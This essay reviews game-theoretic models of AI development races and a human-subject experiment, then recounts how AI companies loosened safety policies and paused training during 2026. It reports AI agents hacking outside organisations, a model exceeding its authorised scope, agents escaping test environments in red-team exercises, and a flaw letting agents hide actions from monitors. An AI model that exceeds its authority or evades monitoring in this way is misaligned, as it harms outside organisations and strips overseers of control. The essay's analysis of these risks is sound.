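*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it could go without any precautions, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

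Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that team. Enmity runs from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, which makes a rival's win 40% as bad as a disaster.

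Now suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth almost s − Δ to the team behind, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The team behind will overtake if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which rearranges to s > Δ/e. The leader can raise its safety as far as Δ/e without giving the other team a reason to overtake, and it has no reason to stop short of that, because it wins either way. Safety can't exceed 1, so

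leader's safety = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Suppose complete safety takes ten months of work and each month removes a tenth of the risk. A lead of 0.2 is then two months, and the leader spends four months on safety. To win, the team behind would have to spend less than two months on safety, giving it less than a 20% chance of success, worth just under 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so the team behind would gain nothing by winning this way. If the leader spent six months instead, the team behind could win by spending just under four, and would get almost 0.4 instead of the 0.3 from letting the leader win.

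Both teams would do better with complete safety. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the team behind would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But they can't sustain it without an agreement, because the team behind could cut its safety work to just under eight months, win, and get almost 0.8. The leader would then cut its own safety work to get back in front, and both would keep cutting until the leader did four months and the other team did two.

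| Change to the example | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 60% |
| The lead grows from two months to four | 0.8 | 20% |
| Enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Complete safety takes five months instead of ten | 0.8 | 20% |
| The lead disappears | 0 | 100% |

Cutting the time that complete safety takes reduces the safety tax, and here it works as well as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Bova and colleagues show that teams can also reduce enmity by promising part of their winnings to causes their rivals value.

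"Enmity" measures how bad losing the race would be for a team compared with a disaster, so a team can have high enmity without hating anyone. If a team thinks the disaster would be human extinction, its enmity will probably be low, since few people consider a rival company's success even a tenth as bad. At an enmity of 0.1, a lead of one month is enough for complete safety. But if the team thinks the worst outcome is an expensive product recall, losing the race may seem just as bad, and its enmity will be close to 1.

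### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. They compared teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table shows what their formulas give when enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 1.

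| What the teams know | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they narrow the gap between the leaders. When everyone's capability is known, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five. There is an exception when teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams cut their precautions heavily, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When the maximum capability is 4 instead of 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

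More recent work mostly supports the general result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) finds that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

The result about information is weaker. *Racing to the precipice* says in its abstract that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, but acknowledges in the body that this depends on enmity between the teams. In the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because they can't tell whether they are in a close race. But when they already know their own capability, revealing everyone else's lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. The abstract's claim holds for fiercer rivals with a wider range of capabilities. For example, with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the risk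 rises from 33% to 42% when the teams learn each other's capability.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two competing countries, the chance that country 1 wins is

exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, the winner is a matter of luck. When m is 10, a country whose score is 0.2 higher wins 88% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

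In the original model, two equally capable teams take no precautions, even if they have hardly any enmity, because the smallest shortcut wins the race. If luck also affects who wins, a small shortcut only slightly improves a team's chances. For two equal rivals, the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues imply a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), capped at 1. If enmity is 0.5, safety is 0.4 instead of zero when m is 10, and both countries choose complete safety when m is 4 or less. The certain disaster in the last row of the earlier table therefore comes from assuming that luck plays no part.

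Luck also affects whether countries should reveal what they can do. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive, so luck matters less. In their main example, public information becomes riskier at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.2 in the score wins 77% of the time. They warn that exaggerated claims about rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous, because people who believe them will expect cutting precautions to help them win.

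One historical case is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. By 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had over 1,000. This is good evidence that a false belief about a rival can drive a race, but weaker evidence about precautions, because missile counts don't show how carefully either side built them.

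Another of their changes, counting the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, makes the outlook worse. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's matter, but a losing developer may also test or release a dangerous AI. If both sides' precautions count equally, each side gets less of the benefit of its own care. When countries don't know their own capability, this cuts the safety level by a quarter at an enmity of 0.5 and by 45% at 0.9, unless precautions were already complete.

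A bigger lead may not always reduce the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology before it catches up if its rivals are only moderately hostile or if it isn't very capable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high, since a developer that expects to lose to a hated rival has little to lose by taking more risk.

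### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither defected. If AI development is like this, developers will race unless someone changes their incentives, for example with an enforceable agreement.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. It scores each country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Since safety work slows capability, a country that pauses alone always loses ground, so each one cuts safety work to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from leaving out any penalty for a catastrophe that destroys both countries. The paper justifies the omission by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment as a future one. Some governments may think this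 way, but the paper doesn't show that they should.

Carlsmith argues that the race may instead be a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best by hunting whatever the other is hunting, so the outcome is stable whether both hunt the stag or both hunt hares, though both prefer the stag.

In one example, you and a rival country can each rush to build superintelligence or go slow. If only you rush, there is a 50% chance of extinction. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the two countries share influence over the future.

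He doesn't say how good each surviving world would be, so let a world that you lead be worth 1, a world that the rival leads be worth r, and extinction be worth 0. Assume that a shared world is worth the average of the first two, (1 + r)/2. If the rival goes slow, rushing gives you 0.5 × 1. Going slow gives you 0.9 × (1 + r)/2, so it is the better reply if

0.45 × (1 + r) > 0.5

which holds whenever r is above 1/9. You should therefore go slow if the rival does, unless you think a world that it leads would be worth less than about 11% of one that you lead.

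If the rival rushes, going slow gives you 0.4r. If you also rush, with each of you equally likely to get there first, you get 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4r. This is always higher, so rushing is the better choice. The table shows what you get in each case if r is 0.5.

| | Rival goes slow | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slow | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The best choice depends on what you expect the rival to do. With these figures, going slow is the better choice if you think the rival is more than 46% likely to do the same. If r is only 0.2, that threshold rises to 84%. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling, as Carlsmith warns. Two countries that both prefer to go slow may rush because each has heard the other call a race inevitable.

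If r is below 1/9, each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both would still prefer that neither rushed, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Whether AI development is a stag hunt therefore depends partly on how much the rivals dislike each other, which the racing model calls enmity.

Carlsmith adds that going slow could even be the best reply to a rival that rushes. Suppose that when both rush, both systems get built, and yours has a 50% chance of causing extinction while the rival's has a 60% chance. If those risks are independent, the chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If r is 0.5, rushing is worth about 0.15 to you and going slow is worth 0.20. Going slow is therefore better for you, even though it leaves the world to a rival that is more likely than not to destroy it.

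Other recent models also find that the size of the danger can affect whether competitors race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence can exceed the value of winning, and under some conditions self-interest favours a pause. As a rough guide, a 15% chance of catastrophe outweighs an 85% chance of winning if the catastrophe is more than 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports a similar pattern in work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) on two firms that share a risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

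### What breaks the stag hunt

A stag hunt requires both players to prefer mutual cooperation. Carlsmith worries most about an actor who doesn't believe that AI could take over. Such an actor expects to gain influence by rushing and sees no danger in it, so it rushes whatever the others do. In the example, your best reply is then to rush too, even though you see the danger, and you end up with 0.35 instead of 0.675.

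An enforceable agreement would solve a prisoner's dilemma, because both players want one. But an actor that sees no danger has no reason to sign, since it expects a treaty to delay its benefits without making anyone safer. Others would have to convince it that the danger is real or give it another reason to slow down.

The stag hunt can also break down when officials believe there is some risk. Suppose an official thinks that rushing alone carries a 20% chance of extinction and that there would be no risk if both countries went slow. If he values extinction at 0 and a world led by his own country at 1, rushing is worth 0.8 to him. Suppose he also values a shared world halfway between one led by his country and one led by the rival. If he values the rival's world at 0.5, the shared world is worth 0.75, so he rushes. If he values the rival's world at 0.9, the shared world is worth 0.95, so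 he goes slow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives a related warning that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

The players also need to know what the others are doing. A country that secretly rushes can look exactly like one going slow, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. Having more players also makes cooperation harder. If ten rivals each independently have a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. That is below the 46% needed in the two-country example, though the threshold would change with more players.

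Carlsmith argues that people should look at the payoffs before assuming the most destructive kind of game. He doesn't claim that countries will slow down without enforcement. His argument seems right, but the calculations also show that a fairly hostile rival, a moderate disagreement about the risk or poor information about what others are doing can each be enough to turn a stag hunt into a race.

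### An experiment with human players

These models assume that players calculate their best replies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. Its game is based on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019), in which developers who ignore safety procedures avoid a cost and move faster.

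Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and included 338 of them in the main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

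| Choices in a round | Your payoff | Competitor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 | 1 |
| You Safe, competitor Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| You Unsafe, competitor Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Both Unsafe | 2 | 2 |

The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied took 50 each. Anyone who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds of a 60% game had a 30% chance of a setback.

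These rules make a few shortcuts very attractive. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 units. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, since any lead is enough to win, as in the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues. Even in the 90% group, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 units.

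The experimenters preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the share of Unsafe choices after the first round was almost the same, at 56.4% and 55.8%, a difference of less than 0.03 standard deviations. They also expected people's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

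They added the 10% group later. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation above the other groups. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group, so the groups differed in more than the risk they faced. After they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

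The paper's main conclusions come from exploratory analyses, which the experimenters chose after seeing their predictions fail. The clearest result is that people copied their competitors. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a competitor chose Unsafe, with the other measured factors held equal. But the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more inclined to choose Unsafe overall, gives a figure of about 1.3, which narrowly misses statistical significance.

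The finding in the title, that falling behind drives people to choose Unsafe, is weaker still. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant in a version of the analysis that left out the player's first choice (p = 0.11). When the player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people who fall behind take more risks, but it doesn't establish it.

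The experiment also can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because everyone had a competitor. A comparison group working alone towards a similar prize would have helped. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the race was short and simple and that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In a real takeover, other people would suffer too, which might make some players more careful and others less. Executives and officials also have much more than £2 at stake and have advisers, laws and reputations to consider, so their conduct is better evidence of how they respond to pressure.

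### How competitive safety has to be

If competitors will drop precautions that slow them down too much, developers need safety methods they can use while staying competitive. Carlsmith requires only adequately competitive safety, with a safety tax low enough for developers to keep up with the rivals who actually exist. He contrasts this with fully competitive safety, which means being able to build even the most powerful AI possible safely while keeping up with rivals who take hardly any precautions, and would require a tax close to zero.

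The racing model gives a simple version of the weaker standard. A leader can afford complete safety if the time it takes is no more than

lead / enmity

A leader with a two-month lead and an enmity of 0.5 will complete all the safety work only if it takes four months or less. If the work takes ten months, the leader will do only part of it. It would do all of it if its lead grew to five months or if enmity fell to 0.2. If safety were fully competitive, precautions would take almost no time, so neither the lead nor the enmity would matter.

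Carlsmith's choice of the weaker standard seems reasonable, since demanding full competitiveness would mean preparing for the most reckless rival imaginable. But whether a method is adequate depends on how close rivals are. The delay it causes may be acceptable this year but too long next year if a rival catches up. The standard also requires that no takeover results, so nobody can be certain of having met it until the danger has passed.

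Incautious rivals can also become more careful. Carlsmith points out that almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover, so better evidence of the danger might persuade a reckless developer to take more care, and sharing safety techniques would make that easier. In the earlier example, a shared technique that cuts the time needed for complete safety from ten months to five raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. But if the same technique also helps the other team build AI faster and cuts the lead from two months to one, the leader's safety falls back to 0.4. Real techniques can have both effects. InstructGPT's training, for example, made the model more useful as well as better aligned.

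## What AI developers did when precautions became costly

Between 2023 and December 2026, the leading AI companies generally weakened or abandoned open-ended safety promises, but they accepted delays of a few weeks to some of their most valuable work. Anthropic gave up a promise to pause training, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta adopted policies that allowed them to lower their safeguards in response to a rival's conduct. After AI agents attacked outside organisations in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training, and OpenAI called off a release.

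### Promises that gave way to competition

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised that if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, it would pause training more powerful ones until the safeguards were adequate. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

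In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception to its safety policy. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise itself. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. The policy was also meant to try out rules that governments might later impose, which it could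 still do without an unbreakable promise.

The new condition is much easier for a competitor to trigger. The 2024 exception let Anthropic relax its safeguards only after a rival did something dangerous, while version 3.0 only requires a rival to be close behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If a few months isn't a significant lead, the policy will rarely require Anthropic to pause.

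Anthropic now publishes risk reports and a list of safety goals in place of the promise. One goal, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in the company's public reward programme. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027 and met it in October. Outsiders can use such goals to check whether the company does what it planned, but missing one doesn't oblige it to stop training.

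OpenAI loosened its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), relaying TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly admit the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, based on Fortune's coverage, adds that OpenAI didn't rule out releasing even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The earlier policy had banned the release of any model above medium risk.

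The public admission condition is useful because it lets outsiders know when OpenAI has used the clause. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose one company's unguarded system creates a 5% chance of disaster, and four other companies each decide that releasing their own would add only about one percentage point. If the risks are independent, the total chance of disaster rises to 8.7%, an increase of almost three-quarters, even though each company can truthfully say that it added little.

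Google DeepMind and Meta adopted comparable terms in February 2025. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's use of the precautions depended partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework had no explicit exception based on what competitors did, but it included a test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model would no longer be unique and might need fewer safeguards.

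These clauses are good evidence that competition affects how much safety a company will promise, because the companies wrote that link into their own policies. They are weaker evidence that competition affects what a company does, since it can keep a precaution that its policy allows it to drop.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several other such cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse hacked a company after a configuration mistake gave it internet access. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

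The main pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic stopped different kinds of work. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when the model learns from a huge collection of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

| Developer | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products |
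| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training | Lower-risk training |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Tests in which agents tried to escape |
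| OpenAI, autumn | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Past its planned October date | Sales of earlier models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller-scale research |

OpenAI paused some of its work over the summer because of the attack on Hugging Face and because, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), there was early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let some of this work resume under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stresses that the company did not pause all research, training or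 products. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the run restarted ten days later.

The pause had some visible costs. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $4–15 million on computing to investigate the hack. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but still launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing the pause.

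The new monitoring may set OpenAI's work back more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. If the supply of computing is fixed, work that used to take 100 units now takes 120, so OpenAI loses a sixth of the monitored work. Over a year, that is about two months' worth, more than four times the loss from a two-week pause. The comparison is rough because the overhead varies and much of OpenAI's computing goes to other things. But a company that keeps monitoring after press coverage fades shows more restraint than one that pauses briefly and then returns to its old methods.

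The September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. It also concluded that agents had no easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, OpenAI said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

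Outsiders have limited means of checking whether training was safe to resume. OpenAI restarted on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a separate review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

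OpenAI also gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company halted the model on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent that exceeds its authority is also less useful to customers, so the decision may have been partly ordinary quality control. Even so, OpenAI withheld a finished product because of the kind of behaviour that could lead to a takeover.

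Anthropic made its first pause after incidents of its own. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Anthropic's November delay was different because no incident had forced it. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says Anthropic decided its alignment and security had to improve before it trained its next generation of models. It therefore postponed pretraining from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving over 100 more, including some senior technical leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters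 for its most sensitive models.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models, although it had released updates to its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. It decided to wait 14 days before using any newly trained AI to research future models. If it trained a new model every ten weeks, its researchers would spend a fifth of their time working with an older one.

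Amodei called the delays costly, but it is hard to tell from Anthropic's market value how much they cost. The company listed its shares on 19 November and reached a value of $2 trillion that day. By the time Scripps News reported the delay, the value had settled at around $1.3 trillion. Much of that fall probably came before the announcement on 30 November, and AI shares also fell more widely.

If a US rival is three months behind, Anthropic is giving up almost half its lead by delaying six weeks. The true delay may be shorter, since UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects continuing small-scale research to make up for some of the lost time, though far from all of it. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, a commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computing to the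 next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably come forward if the pause were fake. Moving more than 100 staff is also harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. If the company had planned to start pretraining in November, as Amodei says, it did give something up.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the replies

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for people to control. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

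He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous agents from models too weak to act as agents. He argued that current models offer far more to study. This resembles Bostrom's argument for pausing once a dangerous system exists. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

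His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

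Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The other two depend on others, so Anthropic could support them without itself slowing down. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that if democracies alone slowed by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

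Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk, who heads the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. That evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed work. The day before, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, had reported that Altman told a staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Altman also matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, which Musk and Hassabis did not do in these replies.

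According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own model over safety concerns. If he described the delay accurately, a company can hold back a product for safety without wanting its rivals to do the same.

Evaluators have not had quite the access that Amodei proposed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but says the companies are not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. Competition can therefore weaken a precaution even after a company has adopted it, because full access would expose trade secrets to the evaluators.

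The US government was divided over how to respond to AI. Some members of Congress wanted the House to stay in session to deal with it, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause. President Trump refused to slow development, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). At the end of September he signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies, but it did not require them to slow down.

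After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed the channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The two countries also agreed to hold talks, which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). Neither arrangement commits China to slowing development, and Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of mind there. So when OpenAI and Anthropic paused again, they had no assurance that their Chinese competitors would too.

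### Why the companies slowed down

Perhaps the companies slowed down because they thought it was too dangerous to continue. If so, we would expect them to stop when the evidence is bad, even when stopping sets them back, and not to resume until it improves. We would also expect them to act without a public scandal and let outsiders check the results. Several facts fit this explanation. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, and Anthropic delayed pretraining even though there had been no incident and its written policy probably didn't require a delay. In an account of its safety approach, OpenAI presents its summer pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard.

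The limited outside checking and the short pauses fit less well. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days altogether, and six weeks is also much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for. The companies may have needed only a few weeks to make the repairs they wanted, but pauses this short don't show that they would accept the much longer delay he thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

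A second explanation is that only leaders can pause without falling behind their rivals. If so, companies should pause for less time than their lead, press their rivals to stop too, and become less cautious when a rival catches up. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes more precautions when its lead is bigger. Amodei's warning about China and the condition in Anthropic's 2026 policy follow the same logic. Amodei still rejects stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but he promises to stop if he comes to believe that nobody can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he would discover this in time.

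A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used a calculation to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. The commenter supposed that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping while others carry on would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

The argument becomes much weaker if Anthropic might lose the race anyway. Suppose it is one of three companies with equal chances of winning, and the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic wins and 60% if either of the others does. The overall chance is then (80% + 60% + 60%)/3, or about 67%. Continuing beats stopping by only seven percentage points, and that advantage disappears if Anthropic's presence speeds up the race enough to lower everyone's chances by more than seven points. Amodei accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. Every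 company can make the same calculation with itself as the safe one, so if they all trust their own judgement, none of them will stop first.

Meta's delay is some evidence against the idea that only leading companies hold back, if Zuckerberg described the reason for it correctly. The stronger prediction, that companies will drop precautions when a rival overtakes them, remains untested, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lost much ground by pausing.

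A more cynical explanation is that the companies were improving their image before selling shares or facing new laws. If so, we would expect them to make many public statements before a share sale or an election, sacrifice little, and quietly return to normal afterwards. They do have incentives to behave this way. Mills reports that Goldman Sachs estimates over $7 trillion will be spent on AI in the next five years, and companies will have to outperform their competitors to profit from that much investment. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know they were trying to capture the regulators or influence the election.

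The timing does not fit this explanation well. OpenAI had already dropped its plans for a 2026 share sale by the day Amodei published his September essay. Altman had told Fortune that the company had too much safety work to do and would be better off doing it in private. That may not have been the whole reason, but the postponement makes it less likely that OpenAI was emphasizing safety to prepare for a sale. Anthropic did publish an essay about caution two months before listing its shares, but it announced its longest delay after both the listing and the November elections, when it had less to gain from looking careful. A harsher explanation is that Anthropic kept quiet about a costly delay until investors had bought their shares. Amodei says only that the decision was recent, so it isn't clear whether the company made it before the listing. The accusation also assumes that the delay was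 costly.

OpenAI may also have had practical reasons to pause. Siddiqui reports that in September it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Pausing training could free computers for paying customers. The shortage might have made the pause easier, but it doesn't explain the new monitoring, which uses more computing power.

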